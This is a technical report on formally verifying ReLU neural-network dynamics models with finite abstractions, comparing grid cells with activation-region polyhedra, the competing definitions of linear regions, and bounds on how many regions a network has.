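# Partitioning state space along ReLU activation regions instead of geometric grids

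## Finite abstractions, grids and ReLU dynamics models

A dynamics model is a function that takes the current state of a system and returns the next one. In robotics and control, this function is now often a neural network trained on recordings of the real system. Verifying such a model means proving that it never enters certain states, whichever permitted state it starts from and however long it runs. A long-standing method is to divide the state space into finitely many cells, usually the boxes of a grid, and search a graph of the possible moves between them. If the network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the cells can instead be the polyhedra into which the network's weights already divide the state space. On each polyhedron, the network is an affine function, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

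### The safety question

The state is a vector x of n real numbers, and the model is x' = f(x), where x' is the state one time step later. Applying f repeatedly from a state x₀ gives a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use this form in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* and point out that it also covers a robot controlled by a neural network, because the controller's command depends on the state, so robot and controller together make a single f. In continuous time, f gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state.

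*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) poses the safety question for continuous-time models as whether any trajectory that begins in a given start set ever enters a given bad set. It explains that simulation cannot answer this question because a simulation follows one trajectory at a time, with numerical error, while the start set usually contains infinitely many states.

A safety proof for a network model applies only to the network, which approximates the true system, unless the network's error is bounded. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, require a margin to extend single transitions to the true system. If the network is within ε of the true dynamics, and the predicted successors of one cell all lie inside another cell and at least ε from its sides, then the true successors lie in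 that cell too. Abate and colleagues instead use a solver to prove a bound on the network's error over the whole domain, then add a disturbance of up to that size to the network's output, so that every trajectory of the true system is also a trajectory of the model with the disturbance.

### From infinitely many states to a graph

A finite abstraction is a graph whose nodes are finitely many sets, called cells, that together cover the state space. Its edges are possible moves between cells. Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012), in *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, define the tightest such graph, the quotient, which has an edge from cell C to cell D exactly when at least one state in C has its successor in D. Computing the quotient can be hard, but a safety proof can use a graph with extra edges instead. Extra edges may prevent a proof but never make one wrong,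 whereas a missing edge can. An abstraction is therefore called sound if it has an edge for every move the model can make.

Soundness suffices for using the graph to prove safety. A start cell is one that overlaps the start set, and a bad cell is one that overlaps the bad set. If the model is unsafe, some trajectory begins in the start set and lands in the bad set after T steps. Choosing a cell that contains each state on the trajectory gives a sequence that begins with a start cell and ends with a bad cell. Since f carries each state to the next, soundness gives an edge from each cell to the next, so the graph has a path from a start cell to a bad cell. This holds for every T, so if a search of the finite graph finds no such path, the model is safe for all time.

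A trajectory might also leave the domain the cells cover. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) study networks with random noise and add one node for everything outside the domain, with no path out of that node. The argument still holds if that node is counted as bad.

The converse does not hold, because a path from start to bad in a sound graph may correspond to no trajectory, so a failed proof leaves the question open. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sound abstractions with complete ones, for which a controller works on the graph if and only if it works on the system. Sound abstractions do not require incremental stability, but the construction the paper describes for complete ones does. Incremental stability means roughly that trajectories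 under the same inputs converge over time.

### The grid method

Dividing each of the n axes into k intervals splits the domain into k^n boxes. With k = 100, there are 10,000 boxes in two dimensions, 100 million in four and 1 trillion in six. Reed and colleagues treat this exponential growth as a central obstacle and compress the state before building the graph, in one case from 26 dimensions. *MORALS* (2023), which analyzes robot controllers, also places its grid of cubes over a learned low-dimensional space.

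The boxes can differ in size. Yang and colleagues start from one box and keep bisecting until a further split would add too little entropy, a measure of how evenly the sampled states spread over the boxes. This method fits the boxes to the data without using the network's weights.

Finding the edges then requires the image of each box, the set of all successors of its states. Adams and colleagues consider the exact image of a box under a neural network intractable and enclose it with linear functions that lie below and above the network. *Morse Graphs* (2022) evaluates f at the corners of a box and pads the results using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far f can stretch distances. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, describe a version for systems with a neural controller. A verification tool bounds the controller's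 commands over a box, the equations of motion turn those bounds into a rectangle of successor states, and the box gets an edge to every box that the rectangle overlaps.

The resulting graph is sound but usually loose, partly because the bound on the network is loose. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two neurons are never on together. Better tools give tighter bounds. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses linear bounds that are exact at the affine layers of a network and inexact only at the nonlinearities. In a ReLU network, the remaining looseness in the bound then comes from neurons that are on in one part of the box and off in another.

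The abstraction would be loose even with a perfect bound, because a node records only which box the state is in. For example, let f(x) = x + 1/2, with boxes [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3). In each of the first two boxes, some states stay after one step and others move to the next box, so the graph has two-step paths from the first box to all three. But two steps of the model add exactly 1, so every state of the first box ends up in the second. The graph also has a path that stays in the first box forever, though every state has left it after two steps. Yang and colleagues encounter such self-loops and remove some of them using recorded trajectories, so the repair depends on the quality of the recordings.

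Cai and colleagues call closely related effects one-step error and multi-step error, and show how the two compound. In their illustration, the exact set of states after two steps is a curved triangle smaller than three boxes, but the grid method marks nine boxes as reachable. On a model of an aircraft that taxis by camera, the grid method's reachable set, once it stops growing, is 175% larger than the set they get by bounding the whole control loop at once and running several steps before each return to the grid. Both effects contribute to this difference, as does the baseline's separate treatment of controller and aircraft, which would not arise for a single dynamics network. Finer boxes reduce the looseness from either cause, but more of them are needed.

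### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

A ReLU network alternates affine maps with ReLUs. With two hidden layers it is

f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the matrices W and vectors b hold the trained weights and biases, and σ applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry. A dynamics model has n inputs and n outputs. The function is continuous because it is a chain of continuous functions.

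To see the affine pieces, decide for every hidden neuron whether it is on (its input is positive) or off. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, call this list of ons and offs the activation pattern. A neuron that is on passes its input through unchanged, and a neuron that is off outputs zero. For a fixed pattern, then, σ in each hidden layer is just multiplication by a diagonal matrix, D₁ or D₂, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The network collapses to

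f(x) = Ax + c, with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃.

The states that share an activation pattern form a polyhedron. A first-layer neuron is on where its row of W₁x + b₁ is positive, which is one side of a hyperplane. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the input to the second layer is also affine in x, so each second-layer neuron adds one more linear inequality. The same holds for deeper layers, with longer products of weight matrices. N hidden neurons allow at most 2^N patterns, so the number of polyhedra is finite.

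Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, prove that every single-output ReLU network is a continuous piecewise affine function, and that every such function of n inputs can be represented by a ReLU network with at most ⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ hidden layers. (They write "linear" for "affine", as much of this literature does.) *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) shows that ReLU networks with several outputs are also continuous piecewise affine functions, which is the case a dynamics model needs. A ReLU dynamics model is thus a piecewise affine (PWA) system, whose state space is divided into polyhedra with one affine map on each.

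### Cutting where neurons switch

An alternative to a grid is to divide the state space wherever a neuron switches between on and off. The cells are then the activation regions, the full-dimensional polyhedra on which the activation pattern is constant. Definitions of a region vary and can give different counts. On each cell the model f is affine, with a known matrix and vector. An affine map sends a polyhedron to another polyhedron, which can be computed exactly, so this avoids the over-approximation that comes from bounding the network. The same is true of any smaller polyhedron inside a region, so regions can be subdivided. Neighbouring regions share a face, but their affine maps agree there because f is continuous, so points on the face can safely belong to both cells.

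Tools that verify neural networks in isolation already partly divide the input space along activation regions. Akinwande and colleagues describe how these tools split a hard problem by fixing an undecided neuron as on or off, then compute new bounds for each half. Once no undecided neurons are left, each piece lies within a single activation region and the linear bounds need no approximation.

Abate and colleagues also use activation regions as cells, but they start with a known nonlinear system and train a ReLU network to approximate it. They do this partly so that they can use the result with tools for hybrid automata, which are finite graphs with continuous dynamics at each node. The designers of those tools rarely planned for more than about a hundred nodes, and meshes of boxes or simplices quickly exceed that number.

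### The tent map

A one-dimensional network is enough to make all this concrete. The tent map is

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x in [0, 1].

The network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), which computes the tent map on [0, 1], has two hidden neurons. Between 0 and 1/2 only the neuron ReLU(x) is on, so f(x) = 2x. Above 1/2 both are on, so f(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The activation regions are [0, 1/2], where the slope is 2, and [1/2, 1], where it is −2. (At x = 0 both neurons are off, but a single point is not full-dimensional, so it doesn't count as a region.) The map is named for the shape of its graph, which rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0.

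In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) calls the same function the "mirror map" and wraps the whole formula in one more ReLU, which makes the function zero outside [0, 1] and changes nothing inside. Both input and output lie in [0, 1], so the function can be applied to its own output any number of times (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In a dynamics model, this means no trajectory leaves the domain, so the graph needs no node for states outside it. For example, the trajectory from 0.2 continues 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on.

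The tent map is simple but chaotic. Two nearby states in the same region are twice as far apart one step later, so the map is not incrementally stable. *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps* (2025) gives the change of coordinate φ(x) = (2/π) arcsin(√x), which turns the logistic map 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos, into the tent map.

Two cells and two affine maps describe this model exactly. A trained network of useful size has more regions, perhaps far more. Even a random network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, which Vincent and Schwager use as an illustration, has 166. A region boundary marks where a neuron switches, and it need not be related to the start set, the bad set or the routes that trajectories take between them. Exact cells also do not remove the imprecision that comes from treating a whole cell as one state. This raises the questions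 of how many exact cells a ReLU dynamics model has and whether they are the right ones.

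## What a linear region is

The exact cells of a model are usually called "linear regions", but researchers use that term for at least six different things. One small network with six hidden neurons has between three and seven linear regions, depending on the definition. Most of this disagreement is harmless when the count is only used to measure how expressive a network is. It matters more when each region becomes a node of a graph, because some of the six kinds of set can't serve as cells.

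### From an activation pattern to a polyhedron

Take a network with m hidden layers, weight matrices W₁ to Wₘ₊₁ and biases b₁ to bₘ₊₁. Fix an activation pattern, and let Dᵢ be its diagonal matrix of ones and zeros for layer i, as before. Now go through the layers in order. Suppose that, under this pattern, layer i − 1 outputs Px + q, an affine function of the state x. The neurons of layer i then receive

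Wᵢ(Px + q) + bᵢ = (WᵢP)x + (Wᵢq + bᵢ),

which is affine in x too. Neuron j receives a·x + β, where a is row j of WᵢP and β is entry j of Wᵢq + bᵢ. If the pattern has this neuron on, x must satisfy a·x + β > 0. If the pattern has it off, x must satisfy a·x + β ≤ 0. Each neuron therefore confines x to one half-space. Multiplying the inputs by Dᵢ gives the layer's output, which takes the place of Px + q in the next layer. At the start, P is the identity matrix and q is zero, because the first layer receives the state itself.

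After the last hidden layer, N neurons have supplied N half-spaces, and the output layer gives f(x) = Cx + d with

C = Wₘ₊₁DₘWₘ ⋯ D₁W₁,

d = bₘ₊₁ + the sum over i = 1, …, m of Wₘ₊₁DₘWₘ ⋯ Dᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁Dᵢbᵢ.

For two hidden layers, these are the A and c of the earlier formula. The new letters follow Vincent and Schwager, who use A and b for the inequalities, so the polyhedron is the set of x with Ax ≤ b. Many of the N inequalities are redundant. To test one, Vincent and Schwager drop it and use a linear program to maximize its left-hand side over the states that satisfy the others. If the maximum is no greater than its right-hand side, the inequality is redundant.

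This calculation yields N half-spaces and a map for any list of N zeros and ones, but the half-spaces may have no point in common, in which case no input produces that pattern.

The strict inequalities are a problem because linear programs work with closed sets. Replacing > with ≥ doesn't change f, since a neuron whose input is exactly zero outputs zero whether it counts as on or off. Vincent and Schwager count a zero input as off, while Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, count it as on. Both conventions lead to the same closed polyhedra.

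### A network with six neurons

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The state has two coordinates, which are called x and y here, so x is a single number in this example. There are two hidden layers of three neurons each, and every bias is zero. With semicolons between rows, the weights are

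W₁ = (1, 0; 0, 1; 0, −1), W₂ = (−1, 1, −1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1), W₃ = (1, −1, 1).

The first layer outputs ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Since ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y, the second-layer neurons receive y − ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Adding their outputs with the signs in W₃ gives f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

For example, in the pattern 110 110, the first two neurons of each layer are on. The first layer requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, and it outputs (x, y, 0). The second layer's pre-activations are then (y − x, y, 0), so it requires y − x > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. The inequalities x > 0 and y > x imply the other four, so the region is a wedge. Multiplying the matrices gives C = (−1, 0), so f = −x there.

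Switching the first neuron off and keeping the rest gives the pattern 010 110. The first layer then outputs (0, y, 0), so the fourth neuron (the first in the second layer) receives y instead of y − x. Its half-space changes from y > x to y > 0, although its weights stay the same. Boundaries bend because of such changes, and here the fourth neuron's boundary follows the horizontal axis for x < 0 and the diagonal y = x for x > 0, bending at x = 0, where the first neuron switches.

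The same happens in larger networks. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, for almost all weights, a neuron's boundary lies on a single hyperplane inside each region that the earlier layers create. Conversely, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that the boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, outside a negligible set of networks and provided that neighbouring regions have different maps. Rolnick and Körding use these bends to reconstruct the weights of an unknown network from its outputs alone.

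Earlier layers can also prevent later ones from dividing a region. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example with two neurons in each of two layers. Where both first-layer neurons are off, the second-layer neurons receive only their biases, 4 and 5, so both are on throughout that part of the plane and the other three second-layer patterns never occur there.

In the network of Stargalla and colleagues, only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur:

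| States | Pattern | f |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > x | 110 110 | −x |
| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | 110 010 | −y |
| x > 0, y = 0 | 100 000 | 0 |
| x > 0, y < 0 | 101 001 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | 001 001 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 000 000 | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 010 110 | 0 |

Five of these sets are two-dimensional, and the two with y = 0 are rays.

### Six definitions, six counts

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in common use in the literature. The table lists each definition with the number of regions this network has under it.

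| | Definition | Count |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Activation region: all states that share one activation pattern | 7 |
| R2 | Proper activation region: an activation region of full dimension | 5 |
| R3 | Convex region: one polyhedron in a smallest possible division into polyhedra that meet face to face, with f affine on each | 4 |
| R4 | Open connected region: a largest possible open connected set on which f is affine | 3 |
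| R5 | Closed connected region: a largest possible closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which f is affine | 3 |
| R6 | Affine region: a largest possible full-dimensional set on which f is affine, connected or not | 3 |

For every ReLU network, R6 ≤ R5 ≤ R4 ≤ R3 ≤ R2 ≤ R1. R1 and R2 depend on the weights, whereas R3 to R6 depend only on the function the network computes. Adding a neuron whose output has weight zero can raise R1 and R2 but does not change the other four counts.

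Papers differ in their terms as well as their counts. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* defines a linear region by its activation pattern and disregards patterns whose polyhedron has no interior, which is R2. Hanin and Rolnick call the R2 sets activation regions and use "linear region" for R4. This report uses their terms, so an activation region is always full-dimensional, and a linear region may join several activation regions.

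The count in the example drops from five to four to three because of the states where f = −y. These are the states on or below the graph of ReLU(x), and they form a connected set that contains three of the five activation regions. The set isn't convex, because it contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1/2), where f is 0 instead of −1/2. Two convex pieces are enough to cover it, which brings the convex count to four. The cut between them can run from the origin straight down, down and to the right at 45 degrees, or in infinitely many other directions, so the minimum number of convex regions doesn't determine which regions they are.

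Definitions R4 and R5 look almost identical, and authors have confused them in print. Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, shows the difference with the function min(y, max(−x, −1), max(3 − 2x, −x)). It equals −x on two separate two-dimensional sets, one with x ≤ 1 and the other with x ≥ 3. It also equals −x on the line segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3), which connects the two sets through the interior of the set where the function equals y. A closed connected region can include this segment but an open one can't, so the two sets count as one closed region or two open regions. In total, the function has four closed regions and five open ones.

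An affine region need not be connected. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2022) gives the example ReLU(min(x + 1, −x + 1)), which is zero for x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 and positive in between. The two flat parts form one affine region but two connected regions.

Zanotti proves that if a function of n variables has a single output and k distinct affine pieces, its domain can be divided into at most a constant times k^(n+1) convex sets, with the function affine on each. The constant depends on n. The proof represents each of the k affine functions as a hyperplane in n + 1 dimensions. The other k − 1 hyperplanes cut each hyperplane into at most a constant times k^n facets, and the graph of the function consists of whole facets, each of which lies above a convex set. Zanotti also constructs functions that come close to this limit, so a function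 can have many more convex cells than distinct affine maps.

### What an abstraction needs from its cells

For an abstraction to be sound, its cells must cover every state, and for it to be exact, each cell must have a single affine map x ↦ Cx + d. The cells should also be convex polyhedra, so that one linear program can decide whether any state in one cell moves into another. If the two cells are Ax ≤ b and A′x ≤ b′, the states that move from the first to the second are those that satisfy both Ax ≤ b and A′(Cx + d) ≤ b′. A non-convex cell needs a separate linear program for each convex piece, so joining pieces into one cell doesn't reduce the number of programs.

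Covering every state sounds trivial, since the sets with y = 0 in the example have no area. But a model can send many states onto a set without area. Give the six-neuron network a second output, ReLU(y), by adding the row (0, 1, 0) to W₃. It is now a dynamics model with two states,

F(x, y) = (max(−y, min(0, −x)), ReLU(y)).

Every state with y < 0 moves to (−y, 0), on the horizontal axis. If the cells were only the full-dimensional sets in the table, which are defined by strict inequalities, every trajectory from the lower half-plane would leave the cells after one step. The graph would have no edges for those moves, so a safety proof based on it would be invalid.

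One fix is to make each of the seven sets in the table of patterns a cell, including the two rays. This covers each state exactly once but adds nodes for the rays. A simpler fix is to use only the full-dimensional sets and close them. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* explains that a polyhedron without interior always lies on the boundary of full-dimensional ones, so the closed cells still cover every state. In the example, the positive horizontal axis then belongs to both the wedge above it and the quadrant below it, which is safe because their maps agree there. A state on a shared face produces edges for several cells, which can make the graph looser but never unsound.

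Closing the inequalities can give one region two patterns. In the wedge with pattern 110 110, the sixth neuron's input is exactly zero, so the closed inequalities also hold for the pattern 110 111. A program that lists patterns by testing whether each closed polyhedron has an interior would list this wedge twice. The duplicate doesn't affect soundness, but it inflates the region count. Keeping the original rule that a zero input counts as off removes the duplicate.

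Closed connected regions are a poor choice for a different reason. In the six-neuron network, the region where f = 0 consists of the upper left quadrant and a tail along the positive horizontal axis. The tail's states already belong to other cells, so including it gains nothing and can add uninformative edges. Affine regions have the same tails and may also group states from opposite ends of the domain.

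Stargalla and colleagues state their definitions for networks with one output, but a dynamics model with n states has n outputs, and all of them must be affine on each cell. Activation regions guarantee this, because fixing which hidden neurons are active makes every output affine. The definitions that depend only on the function require overlaying the partitions of the separate outputs. Goujon and colleagues show that if the outputs have κ₁, …, κₙ convex regions, the whole model has at most κ₁ × ⋯ × κₙ, and that some functions reach this bound. For example, two outputs with four regions each can give the model sixteen regions.

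By these criteria, the closed activation regions are the natural starting point. They are convex and cover the state space, each has a known map for all outputs, and the weights determine them uniquely. A smallest set of convex regions would meet the same requirements with fewer cells, but Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether any finite algorithm can even count those cells.

### Merging neighbours that share a map

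The obvious way to reduce the number of activation regions is to merge neighbours with the same C and d. Each merge removes one node from the graph, and the model is still one known affine map on the union.

Neighbouring regions can have the same affine map. Suppose that neuron j in layer i is the only neuron that switches at their shared face, and that its input is a·x + β. Let v be column j of the product Wₘ₊₁DₘWₘ ⋯ Dᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁, which gives the change in each of the model's outputs per unit of output from this neuron. The maps on the two sides then differ by v(a·x + β). This difference is zero on the face, as continuity requires, and zero everywhere exactly when v = 0.

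There are two ways to get v = 0. Every path from the neuron to the outputs may pass through an off neuron or a zero weight. In the six-neuron network, the first neuron feeds only the fourth, which is off everywhere below the horizontal axis, so the two lower quadrants have the same map. Rolnick and Körding give the extreme case, in which a whole layer is off and several adjacent regions share one constant output. Alternatively, the contributions along different paths may cancel exactly, which requires a coincidence in the weights.

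With several outputs, all entries of v must be zero, which can change which regions merge. With the single output f, the lower wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x shares the map −y with both lower quadrants, and the union of the three is the non-convex set described above. In the model F, the map is (−y, y) on the wedge but (−y, 0) on the quadrants, so only the quadrants merge, forming the convex half-plane y ≤ 0. F therefore has five activation regions but needs only four convex cells.

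(A strict reading of R3 would still give five. The half-plane's edge is the whole horizontal axis, while the upper left quadrant touches only half of it, so the polyhedra don't meet face to face. An abstraction has no need of that condition, and the definition of convex regions that Goujon and colleagues use doesn't include it.)

A union of regions with the same map can be non-convex, because boundaries bend and the union keeps those bends. One can then merge only where the union is convex, or accept a non-convex cell and store it as a list of polyhedra. The second option shrinks the graph but also makes it coarser. A merged node has the outgoing edges of all its parts, so the graph may contain a path that enters through one part and leaves from another, even though no trajectory does so. Merging saves memory and search time, but it never improves precision, because each part already had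 an exact map.

Stargalla and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, by Wang, merged activation regions with the same map whenever their closures touched. The function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on the upper left quadrant and on the lower right quadrant, which meet only at the origin. Wang's algorithm merges them, though no open connected set on which the function is affine contains both. The correct test for R4 is whether the regions share a face of dimension n − 1, which linear programming can check.

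How much merging reduces the number of regions depends on where in the network it happens. *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) describes a method that builds up a network's pieces one neuron at a time and merges neighbours with the same gradient after every ReLU. Without this step, the method would have to track every activation region, which would take much more computation. The saving is plausible for a single neuron because its output is zero wherever it is off, even if earlier layers create boundaries there. A whole model's outputs combine many neurons, and a boundary disappears only if none of them passes it on. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for generic weights, most activation regions belong to different linear regions, so exact merging usually leaves about as many cells as there are activation regions. Merging regions whose maps are only similar would remove more cells, but the model would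 no longer be exact on the merged cells.

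## How the number of regions grows

When activation regions serve as cells, the graph has one node per region. The number of regions depends on the network's width and depth, the number of states and the number of time steps, but also heavily on the weights. A model with two states and two hidden layers of 20 neurons can have more than 25,000 regions, but typically has about 800 when its weights are random. Vincent and Schwager trained a model of this shape to imitate an oscillator. It has 248 regions, but the same model applied ten times in a row has 33,946.

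### One hidden layer

The easiest case is a network with two states and one hidden layer. Each neuron switches along a straight line, and the regions are the pieces into which the lines cut the plane. Suppose that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, and draw them one at a time. The kth line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines, and the crossings divide it into k pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so the kth line adds k regions. Starting from a single region, N lines give

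1 + (1 + 2 + ⋯ + N) = 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions, which is 211 for 20 neurons and 821 for 40.

With n states the lines become hyperplanes, but the argument is the same. The earlier hyperplanes cut each new one, which is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, into pieces, and every piece splits one region. If R(N, n) is the number of regions that N hyperplanes make in n dimensions, then R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1), and the solution is

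R(N, n) = (N choose 0) + (N choose 1) + ⋯ + (N choose n),

where (N choose j) is the number of ways to pick j things out of N. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. It is a maximum, which the hyperplanes attain if they are in general position. Roughly, this means that nudging them doesn't change the number of regions.

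Hyperplanes chosen at random are almost always in general position, so with one hidden layer the maximum is also the typical number. A bounded domain can contain fewer regions, because some crossings may lie outside it. If there are no more neurons than states, the formula gives 2^N, so every activation pattern occurs. If there are many more neurons than states, it gives roughly N^n/n!, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 2^n.

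### The maximum for deeper networks

In a model with two state variables and two layers of 20 neurons, the second layer's boundaries bend only where first-layer neurons switch, so they are straight within each of the first layer's 211 regions. The second layer can therefore cut each region into at most 211 pieces, which limits the model to 211 × 211 = 44,521 regions. Counting activation patterns alone would give a limit of 2^40, about a trillion.

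Serra and colleagues tighten this product by taking into account that neurons that are off destroy information. If only one first-layer neuron is on in some region, the first layer maps the whole region to a line segment, and the second layer can cut it only along parallel lines. For L hidden layers with N₁, …, N_L neurons, their upper bound is the sum of

(N₁ choose j₁) × (N₂ choose j₂) × ⋯ × (N_L choose j_L)

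over all lists of whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which each j_l is at least 0 and at most n, N_l, and N_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. The index j_l stands for a number of neurons that are off in layer l, and N_k − j_k is the number still on in layer k, which limits the dimension that later layers can cut.

The difference shows when an early layer is narrow. With two state variables, a first layer of 2 neurons makes four regions. A second layer of 20 neurons can cut the region where both first-layer neurons are on into 211 pieces, and each of the two regions where only one is on into 21. Where both are off, the second layer receives a constant and makes no cuts. The total is 211 + 21 + 21 + 1 = 254, whereas the simple product would allow 4 × 211 = 844. With the layers in the opposite order, the bound is the full 844. Serra and colleagues call this a bottleneck effect, and their exact counts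 for small trained image classifiers, each with 22 hidden neurons in two layers, show a similar asymmetry. For two layers of 20 and two state variables, the refinement changes nothing, because the number of state variables already limits each index to 2, and the limits from off neurons never fall below 18.

An upper bound doesn't show that any network comes near it. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) gave the first construction in which deep networks have many more regions than one-layer networks with equally many neurons, and Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved it. Their construction folds the state space, which means that it sends separate areas to the same place. Let p neurons read a single coordinate x, and add their outputs with alternating signs:

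ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − ⋯

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, rises again to 1 at x = 3, and continues alternating this way over p unit intervals. (These neurons come from the proof in the paper's appendix. The ones printed in its main text would fold at every half unit.) When p = 2 and the interval from 0 to 2 is rescaled to [0, 1], the function is the tent map.

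In a model with two states, ten of the 20 first-layer neurons can fold one coordinate and ten the other. This marks out 10 × 10 squares in the state space, and the first layer maps every one of them onto the same unit square. The second layer's 20 neurons then cut the unit square into 211 pieces. Because all 100 squares land there, the same cuts appear in each of them, for a total of 100 × 211 = 21,100 regions. In general, the construction gives

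⌊N₁/n⌋ⁿ × ⋯ × ⌊N_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ × R(N_L, n),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and every layer has at least n neurons.

It leaves some room for improvement. To the left of x = 0 all p neurons are off, so the layer sends that whole half-line to one point, and later layers cannot cut it. Serra and colleagues rearrange the weights so that no piece collapses. If every layer has at least 3n neurons, this gains one more fold per coordinate in each layer but the last, and the count for two layers of 20 becomes 11² × 211 = 25,531. The true maximum is therefore somewhere between 25,531 and 44,521. (The lower bounds count linear regions and the upper bounds count activation patterns, so both apply to activation regions.) The same formulas show how depth affects the maximum when the number of neurons stays at 40:

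| 40 neurons, two states | Maximum is at least | Maximum is at most |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 40 | 821 | 821 |
| Two layers of 20 | 25,531 | 44,521 |
| Four layers of 10 | 2,612,736 | 9,834,496 |

For a model with one state variable, Serra and colleagues find that the maximum number of regions is exactly (N₁ + 1) × ⋯ × (N_L + 1), where Nᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i, when every layer has at least three neurons. Two layers of 20 neurons can therefore make 441 regions, compared with 41 for one layer of 40. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that the same product limits the number of affine pieces along any straight line through a state space of any dimension.

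Depth raises the maximum number of regions only if the network has enough neurons relative to the number of states. Serra and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many states as neurons in total, a single layer can make more regions than the same neurons spread evenly over several layers. Dynamics models usually have far more neurons than states, so the table applies to them.

### Random weights

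These constructions use carefully chosen weights, but Montúfar and colleagues point out that nearby weights also produce high counts. Each region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights preserves all of them. The change may have to be very small, though, and networks with this many regions may still make up a tiny share of all networks.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, show that a randomly initialised network has far fewer regions than the maximum possible. If the network has a single input, the expected number of regions in an interval is proportional to the interval's length times the number of neurons, however the neurons are arranged in layers.

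The input to a neuron deep in the network is a zigzag function of x, and the neuron switches wherever the zigzag crosses zero. It can switch often within a short interval only if the zigzag makes large swings, which requires steep slopes, or if the swings are small and the neuron's bias happens to put zero in the middle of them. Ordinary random weights make both unlikely, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whichever layer it is in. The folding construction instead makes every neuron in a later layer switch once in each folded copy.

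Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, study networks with one input and one output, standard random weights and nonzero random biases. As every layer becomes infinitely wide, the expected number of points where the slope changes, divided by the number of neurons, tends to 1. A first-layer neuron switches on or off exactly once, and a neuron in any later layer does so once on average over the whole line. They also find that the switches of deeper neurons are spread more widely. If the biases have variance 1, a second-layer neuron switches 0.5 times on average between −1 and 1, and an eighth-layer neuron only 0.3 times. In a bounded domain, a neuron in a deep layer therefore adds fewer regions on average than one in a shallow layer.

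For n states, the main theorem is in Hanin and Rolnick's other 2019 paper, the one on activation patterns. In any cube that isn't too small, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(KN)^n / n!

if the network has at least as many neurons as states. The theorem assumes that

- the weights have a joint probability density,
- the biases still have a bounded density once all the other parameters are known,
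- the gradient of each neuron's input with respect to the state has bounded moments, and
- no two connections share a weight.

The constant K depends on the two bounds. Depth can affect K through the bound on the gradients, but for standard random weights that bound depends only on the sum of 1/width over the layers, which is small for wide networks. The theorem covers networks with one output, but this limit doesn't matter for a dynamics model, because extra outputs add no ReLUs and so no activation regions.

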